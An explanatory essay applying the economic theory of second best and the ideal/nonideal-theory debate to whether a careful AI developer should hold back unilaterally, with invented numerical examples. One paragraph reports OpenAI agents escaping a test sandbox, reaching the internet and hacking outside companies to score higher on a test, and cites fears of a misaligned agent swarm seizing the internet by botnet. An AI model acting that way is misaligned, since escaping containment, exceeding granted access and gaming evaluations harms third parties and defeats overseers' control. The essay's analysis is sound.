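# The theory of the second best and unilateral restraint in AI development

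## Should a careful AI developer hold back when rivals will not?

The argument from second best concerns what a cautious party should do when others are less cautious. Applied to artificial intelligence, it roughly holds that the world would be safer if every company building powerful AI slowed down, but some will not, and a careful company that slows down alone may leave the world less safe than if it had kept going. The name comes from economics, where Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when one condition for an ideal outcome is not met, meeting the others may no longer be best. Leading AI companies now make similar arguments in public. Judging whether they are right requires economics, moral philosophy, and facts about AI companies that are hard to obtain.

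### What a developer can hold back

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what any AI system can do. Frontier developers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and several Chinese companies follow some months behind. Work on a new model starts with pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company then trains the model further, partly to make it behave as people intend (researchers call this alignment), tests it and releases it to customers. The company also uses the model in its own work, increasingly to build the next one. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

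A developer can hold back by pausing training, slowing research, delaying a release, or paying for safeguards that a less careful company would skip. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several such measures on 30 November 2026. As Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), the company put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse, and had limited its own use of one model until it could test more. It was also moving over 100 technical staff from advancing the models to safety and security, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into making models more capable. Smaller-scale research was continuing, and Amodei expected it to recover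 some of the lost time, though far from all.

Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Restraint can also be ongoing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, lists protections that the company promises to keep whatever its competitors do, including filters, limits on access and security controls for models that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons.

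A filter costs a developer money and may drive away some customers, but a delay also lets rivals gain ground. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says the gap between American AI companies is usually a few months at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay is a sizable part of such a lead. The argument from second best mostly concerns restraint that weakens a developer's position, since a safeguard that leaves its position unchanged does not help rivals get ahead.

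Restraint is unilateral when a developer adopts it without any assurance that rivals will do the same. A common rule would bind every developer at once. Conditional restraint falls between the two. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to follow stricter, industry-wide recommendations wherever it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

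One AI developer's caution can't fully protect people if its rivals are careless, because many of the people at risk from powerful AI are not any developer's customers. A restaurant that keeps a clean kitchen, by contrast, protects its own customers whatever happens next door. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a security test. Axios reported that the breach led OpenAI to pause training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

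Harm on that scale would reach the careful developer's staff and customers as surely as anyone else, whichever company's model caused it. The most advanced systems matter most because they have abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for. A developer that eliminates its own share of the risk still faces everyone else's, and it may have protected no one if its caution makes their share bigger.

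### The argument in four steps

A careful developer, for the purposes of the argument, is one that takes more precautions than its rivals do. (A developer that merely thinks it does gets no help from what follows.) The reasoning then goes:

1. If all developers complied with what safety requires, all of them should restrain themselves.
2. Some rivals will not comply.
3. Given that some rivals will not comply, restraint by one careful developer may make the outcome worse.
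4. So the careful developer may, or even should, depart from what full compliance would require of it.

The terms "full compliance" and "partial compliance" come from political philosophy. Under full compliance, every party does what the relevant principles require, and under partial compliance only some do. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, mainly asked which principles would govern a society where everyone acts justly and does their part. He distinguished this "strict compliance" theory from partial compliance theory, which covers responses to injustice, including punishment, just war and civil disobedience. Philosophers usually call the two ideal and nonideal theory, although Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, points out that people also use these labels to contrast utopian with realistic theories, and theories of the final goal with theories of the next improvement.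 Rawls granted that the nonideal problems are the urgent ones, but he began with ideal theory because he believed it offered the only basis for understanding them systematically. Critics reply that ideal theory shows when someone has fallen short but leaves open what everyone else should do about it. For some purposes, assuming compliance is plainly inappropriate. As May observes in *Why Strict Compliance?* (2021), nobody should argue for a particular speed limit by presuming that every driver will obey it.

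Rawls wrote about the major institutions of a society, and he warned that his principles might not work for private associations. It is therefore safer to apply his vocabulary to AI companies than his principles. In that vocabulary, step 1 belongs to ideal theory, step 4 belongs to nonideal theory, and steps 2 and 3 give the reasons for moving from one to the other.

Step 1 is a moral principle about a world in which all competitors comply, so what they are likely to do doesn't count for or against it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes one such world. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and they all put precautions in place before resuming.

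People who accept some version of step 1 disagree about how much restraint it requires. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down. One of his reasons against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason does not apply to step 1, because under full compliance those states would hold back too. His other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, do apply. Someone who finds them strong enough to reject restraint even under full compliance does not need the argument from second best, because they have no requirement to depart from.

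Step 2 is a forecast. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. The statement, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Then, on one Saturday in September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). So if rivals do not slow down, it is probably because they favour a slowdown but are waiting for one another. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on mutual action and, to an extent, on government. The forecast could be wrong from the start,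 or the careful developer could make it false by slowing down, if a rival was only waiting for somebody else to go first.

Step 3 is a causal claim that compares two worlds with uncooperative rivals, one in which the careful developer holds back and one in which it does not. Even if the forecast in step 2 is entirely correct, this comparison could still favour restraint. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem supports the word "may" in step 3 only in the weak sense that restraint *could* make things worse, whereas a company deciding whether to pause needs to know whether it *would*, and by how much. Amodei writes that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices with more force, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

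Step 4 is a moral inference that assumes, as the earlier steps do not, that what a developer ought to do depends on the consequences. Someone who thinks building a dangerous system is wrong, whatever others build, can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4. The wording of step 4 also obscures the difference between permission to carry on (*may*) and a duty to do so (*should*).

Other people's noncompliance does not always reduce what a person owes. Valentini imagines Sandra, a rich citizen of an unjust society, who gives away the share of her wealth that would end poverty if everyone gave theirs. Nobody else gives. Sandra could help many more people at little cost to herself, and many would think that she ought to give more than her fair share. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, but the campaign has too few people for extra hours from him to achieve much, so perhaps he owes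 only those five hours. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all such cases. If its rivals do not hold back, a careful developer might need to do more in some respects, such as safety research that others can use, even if it is excused for showing less restraint in other respects.

A departure can also be a matter of degree. Anthropic's waiting period for new models is 14 days, but Rojas reports that Amodei recommends 60 days or more for legislation that would bind his rivals too.

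### Futile restraint and harmful restraint

Arguments against holding back alone tend to combine several claims. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that any company that slows down by itself risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. This risk to the company helps explain why rivals may not hold back, but a company can lose its lead without the world becoming more dangerous.

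Another claim is that one developer's restraint achieves little. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train new models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", a remark quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). In the policy, Anthropic made the stronger claim that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". The two claims are easy to confuse, and PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's warning to explain why restraint was futile. The argument from second best depends on the stronger claim, that one developer's restraint does harm.

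The difference shows up in a simple piece of bookkeeping:

change in total risk = risk added elsewhere − risk removed at the careful developer

Restraint is futile if it leaves total risk almost unchanged and harmful if it increases total risk. If rivals carry on as they would have anyway, and the careful developer was not protecting anyone from them, its restraint adds no risk elsewhere and total risk falls, if only slightly. Rivals' refusal to hold back therefore cannot by itself make restraint harmful. Restraint does harm only if it increases the risk from other sources by more than it reduces the risk from the developer's own work.

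Anthropic says risk could rise in two ways if careful developers stop while rivals continue. The companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of the field, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Both are plausible. But a company that uses this argument has to show that its stopping would have at least one of these effects, and that the added risk would outweigh the risk removed. Someone who claims only that stopping would make no difference needs less evidence. For example, good grounds for thinking that a rival will build much the same system, about as dangerously, a few weeks later would be enough.

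Futility also supports a weaker conclusion than harm does. In another of Valentini's cases, the authorities are about to jail an activist, Luc, unjustly. Enough protesters could get him off, but nobody except Jason is thinking of turning up. Valentini finds it far from obvious that Jason still ought to protest, since he would achieve nothing and attract hostility. So perhaps he may stay at home, but nothing in the case makes it wrong for him to go. Staying at home is also easier to justify than carrying on with development, because Jason adds nothing to the injustice by staying away, while a developer that declines to hold back keeps building the hazardous technology itself. To argue on safety grounds that it should carry on, and not merely that it may, the developer has to show that holding back would do harm.

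So far Anthropic has not claimed that the harmful situation exists. The July 2026 version of its policy describes it as one that "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. In November the company delayed its next model without waiting for other developers to do the same. If restraint by a single developer always made the world less safe, that delay would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standards. The company presumably thinks the harm depends on how long a developer stops and how close behind the others are.

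## The second-best theorem and a two-developer example

Economists often explain the theory of second best with a monopolist that pollutes. The monopolist has no competitors, so it can keep its price high by producing less than it should. It also has a reason to produce more than it should, because it doesn't pay for the harm its pollution does. These two faults have opposite effects on output, so a government that corrects only one of them can leave people worse off.

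In an invented example, buyers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to make, and each does 30 of harm to the neighbours. The benefit to society is the units' value to buyers, minus the cost of making them and the harm they do.

| What the government does | Units made | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1,200 |
| Breaks up the monopoly | 80 | 800 |
| Taxes each unit by 30, the harm it does | 25 | 937.5 |
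| Both | 50 | 1,250 |

The best outcome requires both competition and a pollution tax, but with these numbers, either one alone is worse than doing nothing. If each unit caused less than 20 in harm, breaking up the monopoly would help even without the tax.

### The theorem

Lipsey and Lancaster proved a general version of this result for any number of goods. Wiens (2019) goes through their proof step by step in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. An economy produces quantities x₁, …, xₙ of n goods. A function F(x₁, …, xₙ) measures how well off society is, and a constraint Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes the combinations of goods the economy can produce. The problem is to maximize F subject to the constraint.

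Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F rises when the economy produces slightly more of good i and the same amount of everything else, and Φᵢ for the same rate of change in Φ. The standard method for such problems is to form the expression

L = F − λΦ

where λ is a number still to be found, and to set the derivative of L with respect to each quantity equal to zero. This gives Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every good. Dividing the equation for good i by the equation for good n gets rid of λ:

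Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ

The left side is how much of good n people would give up to have a little more of good i. The right side is how much of good n the economy must give up to produce it. If people would trade two loaves of bread for another fish, and producing it requires giving up only one loaf, they would be better off with more fish and less bread. At the best outcome no such improvement remains, so the two sides are equal for every good. Economists call these equations the Paretian conditions, after Vilfredo Pareto.

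Now suppose that something prevents the economy from meeting the condition for good 1. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote this as an extra constraint:

F₁ / Fₙ = k Φ₁ / Φₙ, where k ≠ 1

For example, a monopolist may charge k times what an extra unit of good 1 costs to make, and nobody can stop it. The economy could still meet all the other conditions, and the question is whether it should. The method is the same as before, with a second multiplier μ for the new constraint (and β in place of λ, since its value will differ):

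L′ = F − βΦ − μ(F₁ / Fₙ − k Φ₁ / Φₙ)

Setting the derivatives to zero now gives Fᵢ = βΦᵢ + μHᵢ, where

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ) / Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ) / Φₙ²

Dividing by the equation for good n gives the second-best conditions:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Φᵢ + (μ/β)Hᵢ) / (Φₙ + (μ/β)Hₙ)

These conditions differ from the Paretian ones unless the H terms are zero or cancel. Hᵢ measures how producing more of good i changes the expression in the extra constraint. It appears because the blocked ratio depends on the quantities of all the goods, so changing any of them can make the monopolist's distortion more or less harmful. Because of this side effect, the economy produces more or less of good i at the second-best outcome than the Paretian condition would require.

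The formula for Hᵢ contains cross-derivatives such as F₁ᵢ, which measures how the value of an extra unit of good 1 changes when people have more of good i. More milk may make coffee more valuable, while more tea may make it less valuable. The general theory doesn't determine the signs of these terms, so it doesn't determine whether the economy should produce more or less of good i. Lipsey and Lancaster concluded only that "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

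An example about import taxes shows how much the signs matter. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises it from the original article. A small country makes good X and imports goods Y and Z at fixed prices. It has a tariff on Z that it cannot change, so its people buy too much X and too little Z. What tariff should it put on Y? With no tariff on Z, the answer would be zero. With one, the answer depends on how people use Y:

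- If people consume Y together with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the tariff on Z, since this discourages them from buying X.
- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the tariff on Y should be above zero but lower than the tariff on Z.
- If people consume Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y, since this encourages them to buy Z.

The effect can be large. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, worked out a case with three equally important goods, where X is untaxed, Y has a tax the government cannot remove, and Z has a tax it can. If the tax on Y is 10%, the best tax on Z is 4.6%, and abolishing any tax on Z of up to 9.6% makes people worse off. If the tax on Y is 100%, the best tax on Z is about 26%, and abolishing any tax on Z of up to 61% makes people worse off. In an undistorted economy, abolishing the tax on Z would be the right policy.

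The example needs a third good. If Y and Z were the only goods, the government could tax Z at the same rate as Y, which would correct the ratio between their prices and restore the first-best outcome. This is impossible when X is untaxed, because any tax on Z that improves the price ratio between Y and Z worsens the ratio between X and Z. The best tax on Z is a compromise between these two effects.

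Pareto and Paul Samuelson had already observed that if an economy cannot meet some of the conditions, meeting the others need not improve matters. James Meade analysed many examples and introduced the name "second best" in a 1955 book on trade. Lipsey then noticed that his colleagues kept proving the same result about different taxes and tariffs. According to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025), Lipsey and Lancaster later gave different accounts of who had the idea for a general theorem, but they agreed that Lancaster wrote the proof, so quickly that the published version contained errors, which they later corrected. Lancaster illustrated the theorem with an economy that had a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody can change and a monopoly that the government regulates. He showed that the regulated monopoly should generally charge more than the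 cost of making an extra unit, although in an ideal economy it would charge exactly that.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that once one first-best condition fails, meeting one more of the others may not be an improvement. Economists had often assumed that it must be, and now they have to check. In some cases they will find that the original condition is still the right one to meet.

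Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston described an important class of such cases in 1965. They pointed out that the remaining conditions still hold for parts of the economy that are separable from the part with the problem, meaning that what happens in one has no effect on what is best in the other. The formula for Hᵢ shows why. Suppose that F and Φ are both sums of separate terms, one for each good. Then the cross-derivatives between different goods are zero, and Hᵢ is zero for every good except 1 and n. For any other two goods, i and j, the second-best condition is

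Fᵢ / Fⱼ = Φᵢ / Φⱼ

which is what it was before. The conditions that compare these goods with good n can still change, because good n is part of the blocked ratio. This is why the tax on Y affected the best tax on Z in Lipsey's calculation, even though his measure of welfare was a sum of separate terms. Only the ratio between Z and the untaxed good X was at stake there, and X plays the part of good n.

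Lipsey accepts that separable parts of an economy, which have no influence on each other, cannot create a second-best problem, but he says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated real cases. Wiens likewise reports that economists regard separability as a special case in an economy with thousands of products. Economists therefore presume that parts of an economy interact, but that presumption doesn't automatically carry over to AI companies, where the question is whether one particular company's restraint affects its particular rivals, and by how much.

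The theorem also doesn't imply that more violations are better. If one tax makes a second tax worthwhile, it doesn't follow that a larger second tax would be better, or that a third would help. In Lipsey's case with a 10% tax on Y, a 5% tax on Z is better than no tax on Z, but a 20% tax is worse than none. Someone who has justified departing from the ideal rule still has to show how far to depart and in which direction, and the theorem helps with neither. More generally, Lipsey says that the effect of any one policy depends on the specific context.

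The theorem is also about ratios. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, notes that it doesn't show that the best achievable outcome must differ from the ideal one in the amount of everything. He also notes that the proof applies to things where getting more of one means getting less of another. The result requires something that prevents the economy from meeting one of the Paretian conditions, and an ordinary shortage doesn't do that. If an economy has less farmland than its planners had hoped, Φ changes and everyone is poorer, but it is still best to meet all the conditions.

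Lipsey and Lancaster treated that obstacle as fixed. One critic objected that a real monopolist would not keep charging k times its costs as demand changed, and Lipsey agreed, saying k was only an illustration. The same critic doubted that any imperfection is "so enduring and stiff" that a whole system should adjust to it. This doubt matters more for AI than for tariffs, because rival companies may change their plans when a leading developer changes its own.

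Lipsey himself came to think that nobody could calculate a second-best outcome for a whole economy, because a real economy contains monopolies, taxes, pollution, missing information and many other distortions. He thought research and development made this even harder, because companies looking for the same breakthrough often place different bets, and nobody knows the probabilities needed to tell in advance which bet is better. Under those conditions, he argued, economists cannot even define what an efficient outcome requires. A frontier AI developer is in much the same position, so any numbers in an argument about its restraint serve only to illustrate the reasoning.

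### Two developers

In this example, two companies compete to build the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The careful developer can choose how much to restrain itself, while its rival doesn't restrain itself at all. Only the company that finishes first can cause the catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

Let s be the careful developer's restraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Restraint makes its system safer but also makes it less likely to arrive first:

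- The careful developer arrives first with probability 0.8 − 0.7s.
- If it does, its system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4 − 0.35s.
- If the rival arrives first, its system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5.

To get the total risk, multiply each company's chance of arriving first by the danger of its system, then add the two results:

total risk = (0.8 − 0.7s)(0.4 − 0.35s) + (0.2 + 0.7s)(0.5) = 0.42 − 0.21s + 0.245s²

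| Restraint (s) | Careful developer arrives first | Danger if it does | Risk from careful developer | Risk from rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 32% | 10% | 42% |
| 3/7 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 6/7 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 40% | 42% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 45% | 45.5% |

If the careful developer restrains itself fully, the risk from its own work falls by 31.5 percentage points, almost to zero. But the risk from the rival rises by 35 points, so total risk is 3.5 points higher than if the careful developer had not restrained itself. This is harmful restraint in the strict sense, even though it makes the developer's own system eight times safer.

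Still, the best choice is substantial restraint. Total risk is lowest at s = 3/7, where the developer's chance of arriving first has fallen from 80% to 50%. Risk stays below the original 42% until s reaches 6/7, and restraint beyond that point raises it above 42%. If a developer learned only that full restraint would backfire, and therefore chose no restraint, total risk would be 4.5 percentage points higher than at the best choice.

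This pattern arises because losing the lead matters more as the careful developer becomes safer. At the start, being overtaken by the rival raises the chance of catastrophe only from 40% to 50%, but near full restraint it raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Meanwhile, the benefit of extra precautions shrinks because they matter only if the careful developer arrives first, which becomes less likely.

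If both companies restrained themselves fully, each one's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the first-best total risk is 5%, whichever company arrived first. If the rival holds nothing back, the second best is the lowest risk the careful developer can achieve alone, which is 37.5%, more than seven times as high. In this example, the careful developer can reduce risk much less by choosing its own restraint well than the two companies could together.

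What if restraint had no effect on who arrived first? The careful developer would keep its 80% chance, and total risk would be

0.8 × (danger of its own system) + 0.2 × (danger of the rival's system)

This is a sum of two separate terms, so the careful developer should make its own term as small as possible whatever the rival does. Full restraint would then reduce total risk from 42% to 14%. The case is a simple counterpart of separability. In the original example the two companies' risks interact, because restraint changes the weights 0.8 and 0.2 as well as the danger of one system. (The example is not a direct application of Lipsey and Lancaster's proof, since it has a single choice and no ratios to equalise, but the interaction causes trouble in the same way.)

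The best level of restraint therefore depends on how much restraint changes the odds of arriving first. In the example, full restraint lowers the careful developer's chance by 70 percentage points. If the drop were 35 points or less, full restraint would be best. If it were between 35 and about 62 points, partial restraint would be best, but full restraint would still be better than none. Full restraint is worse than none only if the drop exceeds about 62 points. Even if full restraint removed all 80 points, making the rival certain to arrive first, the developer should still choose a restraint of about 0.36.

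With other numbers, no restraint at all is best. Suppose the careful developer's system has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without restraint and a 5% chance with it, and everything else stays the same. Total risk is then 18% with no restraint, and any restraint increases it. So a reckless rival that would take the lead is not enough to justify a developer using no restraint. The developer's own work must also be much safer than the rival's already, or further restraint must make it hardly any safer. A company that describes its own unrestrained systems as nearly as dangerous as everyone else's would find it hard to justify using no restraint.

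The answer also depends on how dangerous the rival's system is. With the original numbers, full restraint is worse than none if the rival's system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but better than none if that chance is below 45%. A developer choosing between full restraint and none would have to know whether the risk from its rival's system was above or below 45%.

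## Does getting closer to an ideal make things better?

No developer knows how dangerous its rival is to within a few percentage points, so it might take a shortcut and argue from the ideal. The best outcome is one where every developer holds back, so if one does, the argument goes, the world gets a little closer to that outcome and is therefore a little better.

People often reason about justice in the same way. The Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) gives an example from university admissions. In a perfectly just society, race would not affect who gets into a prestigious university. A philosopher might therefore conclude that policies to remove discrimination from the selection process are justified in today's imperfect society. But if applicants' race has already affected their schooling, a process that ignores race may preserve the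 resulting disadvantage. The conclusion could still be right, but it doesn't follow from how a perfectly just society would admit students.

Both arguments depend on the approximation claim:

If outcome A is closer to the ideal than outcome B, then A is better than B.

The trouble starts with the word "closer". *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, which applies the theory of second best to debating, notes that there is more than one way to think about an ideal and its approximation. Suppose the ideal is for three AI developers all to hold back, and only one does. Whether this brings the world closer depends on the measure:

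- **Conditions met.** The ideal has three conditions, one for each developer. The world now meets one of them instead of none, so it is closer.
- **Resemblance.** In the ideal world, the most advanced AI system also has strong safeguards. If the pause gives the lead to a company with weak ones, the world may resemble the ideal less than before.
- **Steps remaining.** Only two developers still have to agree, which sounds like progress. But if the pause costs the careful developer its influence over the other two, getting them to agree may have become harder.

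An argument can go wrong by switching between these measures. Someone might count conditions to show that a lone pause brings the world closer to the ideal, then assume that it also makes the world more like the ideal in the ways that matter. Even on a single measure, being closer to the ideal doesn't guarantee a better outcome. For example, a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river is nearly finished, but people still can't use it to cross.

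### A car and two pills

Avishai Margalit discussed this question in "Ideals and Second Bests" (1983). The best-known example comes from Robert Goodin's "Political Ideals and Political Practice" (1995), which Wiens quotes. A buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. The dealer has none, but does have a new silver Ford, which matches the ideal in two of three respects, and a year-old black Mercedes, which matches it in none. Counting matches would favour the Ford, but the buyer may prefer the Mercedes, presumably because they care more about luxury than about colour or a year's wear.

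Goodin drew the same lesson for politics. Ideally a society would have liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity, but perhaps it can have the first three only if it is very poor. Such a society would achieve three of the four ideals, but its people might still prefer a richer society that achieved fewer.

He also conceded that the problem arises mainly when people describe an ideal by its surface attributes, such as a market economy or open borders, rather than by the values behind them. On his view, those values stay the same in every situation, and only the best way to achieve them changes. A pause in AI training is a surface attribute in this sense, because it is something a company does, and people usually want it for what they expect it to prevent.

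David Estlund explained the mistake without using economics. He has no general objection to ideals, and his paper *Utopophobia* warned that telling political philosophers not to be utopian could have a "chilling effect". But his 2020 book of the same name rejects a principle he calls Superset, which says roughly that one outcome is better than another if it meets all the valuable conditions the other meets and at least one more. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, by Hammerton and Patra, discusses the principle in detail.

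Their version of one of Estlund's examples shows how getting closer to an ideal can fail to make things better. A doctor prescribes two pills. Pill A controls a serious heart condition, and pill B relieves pill A's debilitating side effects.

1. Taking both pills is best.
2. According to Superset, taking only pill A is better than taking neither, because it meets one of the two conditions. The same goes for taking only pill B.
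3. But pill B alone relieves side effects that the patient doesn't have, and pill A alone causes side effects with nothing to relieve them. If these are bad enough, the patient is better off with neither pill.
4. So Superset is false, and "both is best" doesn't imply "one is better than none".

Now suppose the doctor prescribes a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. Using both is again best, but here either one alone is better than nothing, because they work independently. We can tell the two prescriptions apart only if we know what the medicines do. Likewise, knowing that it would be best for all AI developers to hold back isn't enough to determine whether one developer's restraint is more like the eye drops or the heart pill.

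### When closeness is a good guide

Hammerton and Patra think Estlund's account is too narrow, because people also approximate an ideal by degrees. Suppose a government pays $1,000 into a person's retirement fund if that person contributes at least $1,000. Someone with only $900 might contribute all of it because it is close to $1,000, but would get nothing from the government. A pause could work the same way if it helped only when it lasted long enough to finish some piece of safety research.

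They also think Estlund's account is too harsh. People can reason by approximation without believing a principle as sweeping as Superset. They may believe only that closeness to the ideal is a fairly reliable sign of value for the things they are comparing. For example, weight is a perfect guide to the value of plain pieces of gold from the same foundry, and a decent guide to the value of gold jewellery, where craftsmanship also matters. It is a poor guide for comparing a new coin, an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died. An argument from approximation can therefore be strong, weak or worthless, depending on what is being compared.

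In their account, one option is closer to the ideal than another only if it does at least as well on every relevant feature and better on at least one. The Ford fails this test against the Mercedes because it is less luxurious. So the buyer who chooses the Ford is wrong about which car is closer, regardless of whether closer is better. A year-old silver Jaguar would pass the test if it were more luxurious than the Mercedes.

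A lone pause adds one restrained developer, which counts in its favour. But if it also makes a dangerous system more likely to arrive first, the world is worse in another relevant respect, so it is neither closer to the ideal nor further from it. To call the pause a step towards the ideal, its supporters would have to exclude that second feature from the comparison or show that the pause doesn't affect it.

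### From policies to principles

Goodin confined the problem to policies and institutions. Wiens argues that it also affects some of the principles they are meant to serve. He imagines people who judge societies by several criteria, such as freedom, equality and security. They combine the criteria into a single measure of value, with trade-offs because more of one means less of another. The ideal society is the one with the highest value. Its principles describe the best balance between each pair of criteria, such as how much freedom there should be relative to equality.

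This problem has the same mathematical form as Lipsey and Lancaster's, with criteria in place of goods. Wiens therefore concludes that a society that cannot achieve the ideal balance between two criteria should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between the others, even if it could achieve that balance.

Wiens's numerical illustration has a flaw. He measures value as e × f × s, where e, f and s stand for equality, freedom and security, and assumes that f = 1 − e²s². The ideal balance between freedom and security is then f/s = 2se², and the ideal balance between freedom and equality is f/e = 2es². Wiens supposes that f/s has to be twice what the ideal formula gives, and asks whether society should still keep to the formula for f/e. But both formulas reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that violates the first cannot keep to the second.

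The general proof doesn't depend on these formulas, so a simpler invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a society divides 3 units of effort between freedom, equality and security, and we measure how good the society is by multiplying the three amounts together. The ideal is one unit of each. Now suppose freedom always ends up at twice the level of security, and nobody can change this.

| What the society does | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
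|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the ideal (no longer possible) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps freedom and equality equal | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.864 |
| Keeps equality and security equal | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.844 |
| Keeps neither pair equal | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.889 |

The society could still keep the ideal balance between freedom and equality, or between equality and security, but it does best by keeping neither. This is surprising because more of each criterion is always better in this example and small changes never have large effects, so one might expect approximating the ideal to be safe.

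Wiens emphasises that the result depends on the kind of obstacle. If the obstacle caps one criterion, the ideal balance between the others still holds. For example, if equality can't exceed 0.6 units, the society should have 1.2 units each of freedom and security, the same balance as in the ideal. If equality instead becomes harder to achieve, the society should have less of it, as one would expect. As in economics, the result can also fail when the criteria are separable.

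The argument also applies only to principles that people reach by weighing criteria against each other. Someone who believes that building a dangerous AI system is simply wrong did not reach that principle by weighing freedom, equality and security, so Wiens's theorem is no reason for them to abandon it.

A rival's refusal to hold back fixes its restraint at zero, so it is more like a limit on one amount than a distorted balance. By Wiens's own account, then, it does not trigger the theorem. But a limit on one amount can still change the best amount of something else. In the two-developer example, the careful developer should restrain itself fully if its rival does, but only partly if its rival doesn't restrain itself at all. It should therefore respond to its rival's lack of restraint with less restraint of its own, whereas the society with too little equality made up for it with more freedom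 and security.

So the case against the approximation claim doesn't need the theorem, and Hammerton and Patra argue that philosophers often misuse it. For instance, the theorem requires quantities that vary smoothly, and the colour of a car doesn't. A company that cites Lipsey and Lancaster to explain why it won't pause is relying on a proof that may not cover its situation.

### Closer in what matters

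Schwarz replies that the approximation claim may still be true if people describe outcomes in the right terms. Goodin's buyer should compare cars by what makes a car worth having, and a society should compare outcomes by the things that are good in themselves. Schwarz assumes that such basic goods contribute to total value separately, so that total value is a sum:

V(X₁, …, Xₙ) = V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ)

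Here X₁ is the amount of the first good, V₁(X₁) is the value of having that amount, and so on. If more of each good is always better, Schwarz finds it plausible that the best achievable outcome is also the closest to the ideal, as measured by these goods.

The condition that more is always better matters because, without it, getting closer to an ideal can make things worse. Schwarz imagines a feature whose ideal amount is 7, when only amounts below 6 are possible. If value doesn't rise steadily with the amount, the best achievable amount might be 2, even though 5.9 is much closer to 7.

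Even with that condition, the reply depends on how one measures distance. Suppose each unit of either of two goods adds the same value, and the ideal is 10 of each. One outcome has 9 of one good and 4 of the other, and a second has 6 of each. The first is better, since its total is 13 rather than 12. But the second is closer to the ideal in straight-line distance on a graph (about 5.7 units away, compared with 6.1). The best outcome is sure to be the closest only if distance means the amount of value lost.

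That version of the approximation claim is true but not very useful, because nobody can tell which outcome is closer without first working out which is better. Hammerton and Patra make the related point that someone who already knows how an outcome's features determine its value doesn't need to reason by approximation.

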